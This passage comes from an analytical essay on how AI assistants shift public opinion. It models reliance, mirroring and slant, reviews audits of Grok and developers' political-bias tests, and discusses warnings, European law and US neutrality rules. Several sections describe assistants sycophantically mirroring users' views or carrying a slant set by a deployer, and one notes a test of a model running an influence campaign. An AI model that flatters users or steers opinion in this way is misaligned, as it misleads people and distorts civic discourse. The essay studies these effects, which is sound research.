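Changing stubbornness has the largest effect in the reference population, but changing the assistant's position has the largest effect when reliance is high. The odds of the assistant's weight, q, against the weight of the innate opinions are β(1 - λ)/λ. A 1 per cent rise in these odds raises q by only about (1 - q) per cent, because the two weights must add up to 1. The proportional effect of changing reliance or stubbornness therefore shrinks as q grows. The gap is not part of q, so its effect stays proportional to its size.

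For small changes, a given percentage change in

- the gap changes the shift by the same percentage,
- reliance changes it by 1 - q times as much, and
- stubbornness changes it by (1 - q)/(1 - λ) times as much, in the opposite direction.

Position therefore matters more than stubbornness when q > λ, which is equivalent to β > λ²/(1 - λ)². When stubbornness is 0.3, the threshold is a reliance of about 0.18. For changes as large as a tenth, the threshold is slightly lower, at about 0.15. Reliance never matters more than position, but the two matter almost equally when q is small.

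The same saturation appears if we remove a fixed amount of reliance. Reducing β by 0.025 lowers the shift by 0.0099 in the reference population, where β starts at 0.05, but by only 0.0032 where it starts at 0.40. Out and colleagues find the same limit for a media source. Once its weight is large, the sum of opinions depends almost entirely on how biased the sources are and how unequal their audiences are. Their formula for equal numbers of contacts implies that halving the source's weight would reduce the shift by only 24 per cent with about 44 contacts per person and b = 0.05, as in their Facebook network. Efforts to limit reliance would therefore do most good early, before people depend on assistants for a subject.

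Percentages can also mislead, because their size depends on how we describe a quantity. Raising stubbornness, λ, from 0.30 to 0.33 is a 10 per cent increase, but it reduces susceptibility, 1 - λ, by only about 4 per cent. Reducing susceptibility by 10 per cent would raise λ to 0.37 and lower the shift to 0.0157. Stubbornness would then still rank first at a reliance of 0.40. A fair comparison would use changes that somebody could make in practice, which we can't work out from the formula.

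### The comparison with mirroring

If the assistant half mirrors its users (σ = 0.5), the shift is 0.0110 before any intervention. Halving the gap reduces it to 0.0055, halving reliance reduces it to 0.0057, and raising stubbornness by a tenth reduces it to 0.0097. These proportional reductions are close to those for a fixed voice. Reducing mirroring increases the shift, and removing it altogether brings the shift back to 0.0209.

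A developer that wanted to remove mirroring without strengthening the common push would need another change, such as moving the assistant's usual position from 0.6 to about 0.506 or halving people's reliance on the assistant. An evaluation that scored sycophancy and political slant separately could show less sycophancy and no change in slant, even though the effect on public opinion had nearly doubled.

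### The comparison with retraining

How often a developer updates an assistant does not affect the fixed-voice result, because that assistant's position never changes. Suppose instead that the assistant learns entirely from the average expressed opinion but starts at 0.6, perhaps because of old training data. The population's average opinion always returns to 0.400, but how it gets there depends on the persistence ρ, the share of its old position that the assistant keeps in each round.

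With ρ = 0.5, the average peaks at 0.408 after two rounds. With ρ = 0.96, it peaks at 0.417 after six rounds and is still 0.409 after 26. Slower updating therefore prolongs the initial slant. Slow updating preserves whatever the assistant started with, and it usually helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because the assistant there starts with people's independent information, which is worth keeping.

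The predictive platforms that Wu and colleagues study offer another place to intervene. Their platform makes people less attached to their innate opinions, so an assistant with a fixed position has more influence. If people use both, the assistant's pull becomes

q = (1 - λ)β / (λ(1 - p) + (1 - λ)β)

where p is susceptibility to the platform. In the reference population, p = 0.5 raises the assistant's shift from 0.0209 to 0.0378, and halving p brings it down to 0.0269. A regulator who examined the platform and the assistant separately would miss this interaction, because the platform by itself would seem to have no effect on the average.

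### What an intervention is meant to protect

So far, a smaller shift in public opinion has counted as a better result, but an assistant could move opinion towards a well-supported answer, and an intervention that prevented this would do harm. The survey by Miyauchi and colleagues groups interventions by their aim, such as changing overall opinion or polarisation, and the ranking here also depends on the aim.

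The next table uses the same two camps as before, in which 90 per cent of the attention people give to others goes to their own side. Without an assistant, the average opinion across both camps is 0.400 and the gap between them is 0.409.

| Change | Average opinion | Gap between camps | Pull of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.104 |
| Move a from 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.385 | 0.104 |
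| Halve reliance | 0.411 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Raise stubbornness by a tenth | 0.418 | 0.403 | 0.092 |
| Mirror half of each user's view | 0.411 | 0.400 | 0.055 |
| Switch half of all reliance to a rival at 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.104 |
| Let the camps give each other a quarter of their attention | 0.421 | 0.270 | 0.104 |

A planner who wants to protect the average would choose the rival assistant or move a all the way to 0.4. Neither restores the disagreement that the population had without assistants. Halving reliance or adding mirroring works better for that. Higher stubbornness also widens the gap, partly because people then listen less to one another as well as to the assistant. More contact between the camps has the largest effect in the table, but it narrows the gap, which is an improvement only if the planner is more worried about hostility than about conformity.

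The average opinion may not be the right thing to protect if people are about to vote. Miyauchi and colleagues describe work by Ahmadinejad and colleagues on a planner with a limited budget for changing innate opinions. The planner can easily find the changes that raise the sum of opinions most. But no practical method is likely to come close, on every network, to maximising the number of people who reach a given threshold, such as the opinion at which they would vote yes. The problem becomes easy again if each person's threshold is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person with opinion 0.42 then passes it with probability 0.42, so the expected number of people who pass is the sum of opinions.

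### Accuracy and fairness

Accuracy can require raising a instead of lowering it. Suppose the evidence supports an answer of 0.9, while the public's average innate opinion is 0.4. Moving the assistant from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower the average opinion from 0.421 to 0.410, further from the evidence, while moving it to 0.9 would raise the average to 0.452. Halving reliance on an assistant at 0.9 would then undo almost half of the average's rise above 0.4.

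Out and colleagues define a media source as biased if its position differs from the average opinion of the population. This definition is useful for calculating influence, but it doesn't fit their example of false balance, in which the media gave too much attention to people who doubt climate change. The usual objection to that coverage is that it misrepresented the evidence, and this would still apply if half the public shared the doubts. An assistant that always matched public opinion would be unbiased by their definition, even when it was wrong because the public was wrong.

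Matching the average isn't necessarily fair either, because the average expressed opinion may already give some people too much weight. Acemoglu and colleagues judge fairness by whose information shapes the consensus, and argue that an assistant can redistribute this influence without explicitly discriminating against anyone. In the earlier majority-minority example, the error of 0.092 without an assistant was also the majority's excess share of influence, so reducing the error improved both accuracy and fairness.

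Equal influence gives the most accurate average in that model because everyone has equally good information. If there were instead two groups of equal size, and the errors in one group's signals had a quarter of the variance of the other's, the most accurate average would give the better-informed group 80 per cent of the weight, while equal influence would give it 50. I would choose accuracy for a question about vaccine safety, but for a question about how much to spend on parks, it isn't clear that greater knowledge should bring greater influence.

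### Independence

If the aim is to keep people's opinions their own, the pull matters more than the shift. Moving the assistant to 0.4 removes the shift in the reference population, but the pull is still 0.104. If the company later moved the assistant to 0.9, the average opinion would rise by 0.052. Lower reliance and higher stubbornness both limit how far any future position could move opinions, but a promise about the present position does not. Still, a low pull doesn't prove that people are thinking for themselves, because higher stubbornness also makes them less responsive to good arguments, and full mirroring reduces the pull to zero by telling users only what they already think.

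Competition between sources does the least to protect people's independence. Out and colleagues also analyse two opposed sources with equal audiences over many periods, where the opinion a person expresses in one period becomes their innate opinion in the next. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the average opinion never changes, but each person's final opinion depends only on the sources' positions and weight and on the network, not on their original opinion.

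For example, suppose two people listen to each other and have innate opinions of 0.1 and 0.9. The first follows a source at 0.8, the second follows one at 0.2, and each person gives their source as much weight as the other person. In the long run the first person settles at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. The average stays at 0.5 throughout, but each person ends up on the opposite side of it. They would also have settled at 0.6 and 0.4 if they had started at 0.9 and 0.1.

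## What the available interventions achieve in practice

The formulas rank changes by their effect, but they can't show whether anyone is able to make those changes. Researchers have tested some of the changes directly, and the evidence is much stronger for interventions that change what an assistant writes than for those meant to change how people respond to it.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

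The audit of X's "Explain this post" feature in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* shows how easily a deployer can change an assistant's position. Most of Grok's extra support for pro-life posts came from one guideline, about "challenging mainstream narratives", as the last section described.

For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4 per cent opposed it. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in support is wide, from 9 to 38 percentage points, and the interval for the guideline's effect is 11 to 28. The sample of 78 posts is too small to show that Grok would have no bias without the guideline, but it clearly shows that the guideline has an effect.

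In the fixed-voice model, if a pro-life claim scores 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a pro-choice one 1, the explanations have an average position of about 0.43 with the guideline and 0.49 without it. If the reference population's reliance on the feature were 0.05, removing the guideline would move the average opinion by about 0.0065. To have the same effect, a campaign would have to move the innate opinions of about 36,000 typical people in every million by 0.2. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much these explanations influence their readers.

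X could correct this slant in minutes by removing such a sentence, and any deployer could introduce another slant just as quickly by adding one. Instructions can also make answers more neutral. A Stanford study described by Harrison (2025) found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that prompting many of these models to take a more neutral stance made more users trust them.

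The audit reconstructed the feature through the developer interface of xAI, Grok's maker, rather than observing it on X. The live version could differ if X changed the instructions without publishing the change or if xAI retrained Grok.

### Developers' tests of political bias

Developers can also change an assistant's position and mirroring through training, but they need a way to measure the result. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal wording to a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A language model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

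- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias the most.

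OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any sign of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, almost 1 per cent of political responses could be biased.

Counting biased responses can miss a small, consistent lean. In the fixed-voice model, a lean of 0.02 in every political answer has the same effect as a lean of 0.2 in a tenth of them, but a grader would probably notice the larger lean more easily.

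Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposite political sides, and an AI grader checks whether the model gives both requests equally detailed and well-supported help. The even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 and 94 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

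Two rival models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own on the company's test, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't design the test to favour its own models. But the comparison wasn't equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt (text that a model receives before each conversation) with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

The results also depend on which model does the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

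Newer Claude models score about as high or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 98.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The score rose because the newer model treated the two sides more equally when users asked it for humorous political stories or asked it to try to persuade them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no newer score.

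### Conflicting results from outside tests

Tests by outsiders show that a high score on one measure doesn't settle which way a model leans politically. The design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the developer interface the researchers used doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

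Researchers in a Swedish study gave six models more ordinary work, having them write roughly 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces, social media posts and other texts on 107 political issues. Five of the six usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

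These results are compatible because a forced choice shows which side a model picks when it can't abstain, but not how far its normal answers lean. A model that always picks the Democrat when forced to choose could still describe both candidates fairly in its normal answers. The Swedish tasks are therefore more useful for estimating the assistant's position, *a*, although they cover only one country.

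Even the direction of the measured bias can depend on the test. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reports that The Washington Post found left-leaning bias in 80 per cent of ChatGPT's cases and to varying degrees in other chatbots, including Grok. Convovo published its contrasting results four months later, and the Grok versions may have differed, so the questions may explain only part of the contrast.

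Testing a model is different from testing the product people use. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, but a later Grok model showed a clear slant when it followed X's guidelines for explaining posts.

### Why a test needs users with different views

A test that asks one neutral question can't distinguish an assistant with a moderate position from one that repeats whatever its user thinks. The table compares three assistants that would all give a user at 0.5 an answer at 0.5. The last two columns give the results for the reference population. Without an assistant, its average is 0.400 and the gap between the two camps is 0.409.

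| Assistant | Answer to a user at 0.2 | Answer to a user at 0.8 | Average opinion | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.385 |
| Half mirroring | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.406 | 0.400 |
| Full mirroring | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.416 |

Comparing an assistant's answers to users on both sides of an issue separates mirroring from the assistant's usual position. Mirroring, σ, is the difference between two answers divided by the difference between the two users' opinions. If users at 0.2 and 0.8 get answers at 0.40 and 0.70, σ is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. The assistant's usual position must be 0.6, because half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2 is 0.40.

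Anthropic's test uses paired requests from opposing sides and measures whether the help is equally good, not how far the answers differ. An assistant that fully mirrored each user's views could get a perfect score. A model can also score well without giving balanced answers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its responses, the highest share of any model in the comparison. Users usually send only one of the two requests, so they may see only one side.

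OpenAI's test covers mirroring directly, since amplifying the user's view is one of its five kinds of bias. But the liberal and conservative versions of a prompt are often different questions. For instance, one is about why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, while its counterpart is about the costs of an open border. Good answers to these should differ, so the difference between answers isn't a clean measure of σ.

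A better design keeps the question fixed and changes only what the model knows about the user. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 models in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They asked the models 573 questions, with 22 variations such as adding "I am a Democrat", almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

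Every model that Cen and colleagues analyzed gave somewhat different answers to different kinds of people. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive to who was asking, while GPT-4o reacted most to the user's party. When a self-described Republican asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put more emphasis on Republican priorities and described them as lowering costs and increasing choice. The researchers measured how much the wording and content of the answers differed, not which side they supported, so the results can't be converted into values of σ.

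The researchers also found that a test result can soon go out of date. Some models' answers changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. An update to GPT-4o explains the last change, but they found no clear reason for the other two. Claude and GPT models both changed on 3 September, so a fault in how the researchers collected answers is hard to rule out. Most of the changes were small, such as a different way of declining to predict the election.

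Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that researchers should run similar studies with every American election. Her colleague Sarah Cen suggested that models start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation continues. This would reduce mirroring at the start of a conversation, so developers would need to check the assistant's usual position more carefully.

### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

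*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines how people's opinions change, whereas the tests above examine what models write. It uses the deliberative poll as the standard for whether those changes are desirable. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers a survey again. The advantage of this standard is that people can accept the process as fair without agreeing in advance on which way opinion should move.

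The experiment had 4,088 American participants and covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with one of six models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The models were not instructed to persuade. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals reported that the conversation had changed their views. Across proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was significant for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The conversations about travel produced no such association, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it.

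This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the influence was the right size, because the correlation with the polls would have been the same if every conversation had moved people twice as far. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Deliberative polls are a limited standard too, because somebody has to choose the experts and the reading material, and an assistant could have good reasons, such as newer evidence, to move people in a different direction.

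The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with AI, the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change indistinguishable from zero. The overall spread of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after these conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation. In the mirroring model, a σ near 1 would leave the gap between the parties unchanged. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots made people's views converge on mostly economic decisions, so the topic may matter as much as the assistant.

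### Warnings, labels and balanced answers

If a company doesn't correct its assistant, users might still protect themselves. A warning could lower their reliance, β, and a label could tell readers that AI has altered a post. Readers need help like this because participants in Joos and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell altered LinkedIn posts from unaltered ones.

Warnings have had mixed results. The warnings that Röttger and colleagues gave to writers had no reliable effect. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, neither a warning before the task nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that a short intervention before a persuasive conversation did help.

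One possible reason for the difference is that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them when they expect one, but can't easily see a slant in a suggested sentence. Knowing about open persuasion doesn't remove its effect either. Participants in the US election experiment knew what the chatbot was trying to do and still moved towards its candidate.

Even an effective warning would have a limited effect on public opinion. If it reduced reliance in the reference population by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04, the shift in the average opinion would fall from 0.0209 to 0.0171. If only half of the population heeded the warning, and everyone listened equally to everyone else, the shift would be 0.0190.

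There is even less evidence that labels work. Tsirtsis and colleagues think labelling all AI-generated content could make readers more critical, but say its effects still need research. Readers can't tell from a label such as "edited with AI" which way the edit moved the opinion, so they wouldn't know how to correct for it. They might trust the writer less instead, even if the edit preserved the writer's opinion.

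Showing several viewpoints changes the assistant's answer, so this intervention doesn't depend on users noticing a slant. But in Song and colleagues' experiment, people were no more likely to change their stance after talking to a balanced chatbot than after talking to one that always agreed with them, so the balanced chatbot may have had no effect of its own.

A balanced answer can also influence people, because an answer at 0.5 pulls a population at 0.4 towards the middle. Telling a model to be neutral may not make its answers balanced. Fisher and colleagues found that their neutral model made people more liberal on some topics.

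### Choosing between assistants

Competing assistants can cancel out each other's slants only if their positions differ and people use them in suitable proportions. Some positions do differ, as Burn-Murdoch's simulations placed Grok on the centre-right and three other chatbots on the centre-left. The Swedish study also singled out Grok.

These differences between texts may not lead to different opinions. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the six models influenced people, although participants rated the conversations very differently. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences in influence.

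The user totals that companies publish don't measure how many people use several assistants for political questions. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work and Grok to explain posts on X counts as a user of both, but may ask only one of them about politics. Occasional use of a second assistant would also have a small effect. If people in the reference population placed a tenth of their reliance on a rival at 0.2 and the rest on the assistant at 0.6, the shift in the average would fall by a fifth.

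If we treat the share of Republican picks in Convovo's figures as a position, Grok is at 0.92 and GPT at 0.03. If everyone used both equally, the weighted position would be about 0.48, close to the middle. But if Republicans used only Grok and Democrats only GPT, each group would hear its own side, and earlier calculations showed that this widens the gap between camps when the assistants are far apart. Forced choices exaggerate the distance between the assistants, so these numbers show only the direction of the risk.

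A market with several assistants therefore protects the average opinion better than it protects agreement between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument for local assistants doesn't remove this concern, because it depends on groups differing in what they know, not only in their politics.

### European law

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law has a serious gap because it allows AI systems to introduce political biases when they edit or explain posts. They describe the EU's AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models,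 block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

These powers make the Act easier to enforce, but they don't add a duty to be politically neutral. Providers must document how they train and test their models. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, they must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence votes, but a general assistant isn't intended for that. The Act also requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

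The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models narrows the gap a little. Providers can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. One of the systemic risks it lists is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. This might cover a company that deliberately slanted its assistant before an election, but it probably would not cover an unintended slant.

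Tests for harmful manipulation don't always measure slant, so a model could pass one and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic's *System Card* describes a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones and its targets were simulated.

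The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, fits the Grok feature better. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased edits as such a risk until research shows that the edits change opinions. But the law covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a regulator may not have to wait for that proof.

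In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. That access would help outsiders study the live version of a feature like "Explain this post". A standalone chatbot has the same duties only if it counts as a platform or a search engine, so a company's strictest obligations may depend on whether it builds the assistant into a platform or offers it separately.

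### Neutrality rules in the United States

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of July 2025 takes a more direct approach by requiring models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. It was still unclear that October how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts.

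The order doesn't apply to the assistants the public uses, but it may still affect them, since a company has little reason to train a separate model for each customer. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Tech Policy Press describes companies defending themselves against the right's accusations of bias before the 2026 midterms. This pressure could correct a real slant or create a new one, and a company's statement that its model has become more neutral doesn't show which has happened.

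The order also shows why a definition of neutrality is hard to separate from politics. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models must not favour, and a different government could write the same kind of rule with different examples.

### Who checks the company that makes the correction

The intervention with the best evidence gives one company control over what everyone hears, so critics can reasonably object that it concentrates the power it is meant to check. If X can remove a pro-life slant from Grok with one edit, it can also add a slant that suits its owner. A government that can order X to remove a slant may also be able to order it to add one.

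The company would still have this power if it left the assistant alone, because every assistant has some position, even if it comes from training data that nobody examined, and the company can change it whenever it likes. Deciding not to correct a known slant also affects what users hear. The objection is therefore a better argument against secret or unlimited control than against correction itself.

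Publishing an AI assistant's instructions makes it harder to control the assistant secretly. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the slant to one guideline only because X had published all four. Anthropic also publishes the system prompt for its Claude app. The American executive order lets companies comply partly by disclosing such documents, which is less intrusive than having officials approve individual answers.

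Outsiders have to test an assistant's answers as well as read its published instructions. A reader of X's guidelines could have guessed that "challenging mainstream narratives" might cause trouble, but not that it would favour the pro-life side on abortion, or by how much. Readers also can't learn about slants from training by reading the instructions. Tests are best run in the live product, with users of different views, and after every major update.

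Developers' own tests are useful here because others can repeat them. Anthropic has released its questions and grading instructions, and says it is working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. Still, a company that trains its models to do well on a published test may improve the score without removing slants that the test doesn't cover. Auditors therefore need some questions that developers haven't seen. They also need the freedom to publish results that a company dislikes.

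Competition gives users an alternative if an audit finds a problem, but it can't replace the audit. People won't leave a slanted assistant because of its slant if they don't notice it, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice it. Rivals may also share a slant if they train on similar data or respond to the same political pressure.

These replies support some forms of central correction more than others. A regulator has a great deal of say over assistants' positions if it specifies the neutral answer, but little if it only requires companies to publish their instructions and let outsiders measure those positions. A disclosure rule can't guarantee that a company will correct what an audit finds, but it makes a slant visible to users, rivals and voters, who can then put pressure on the company.
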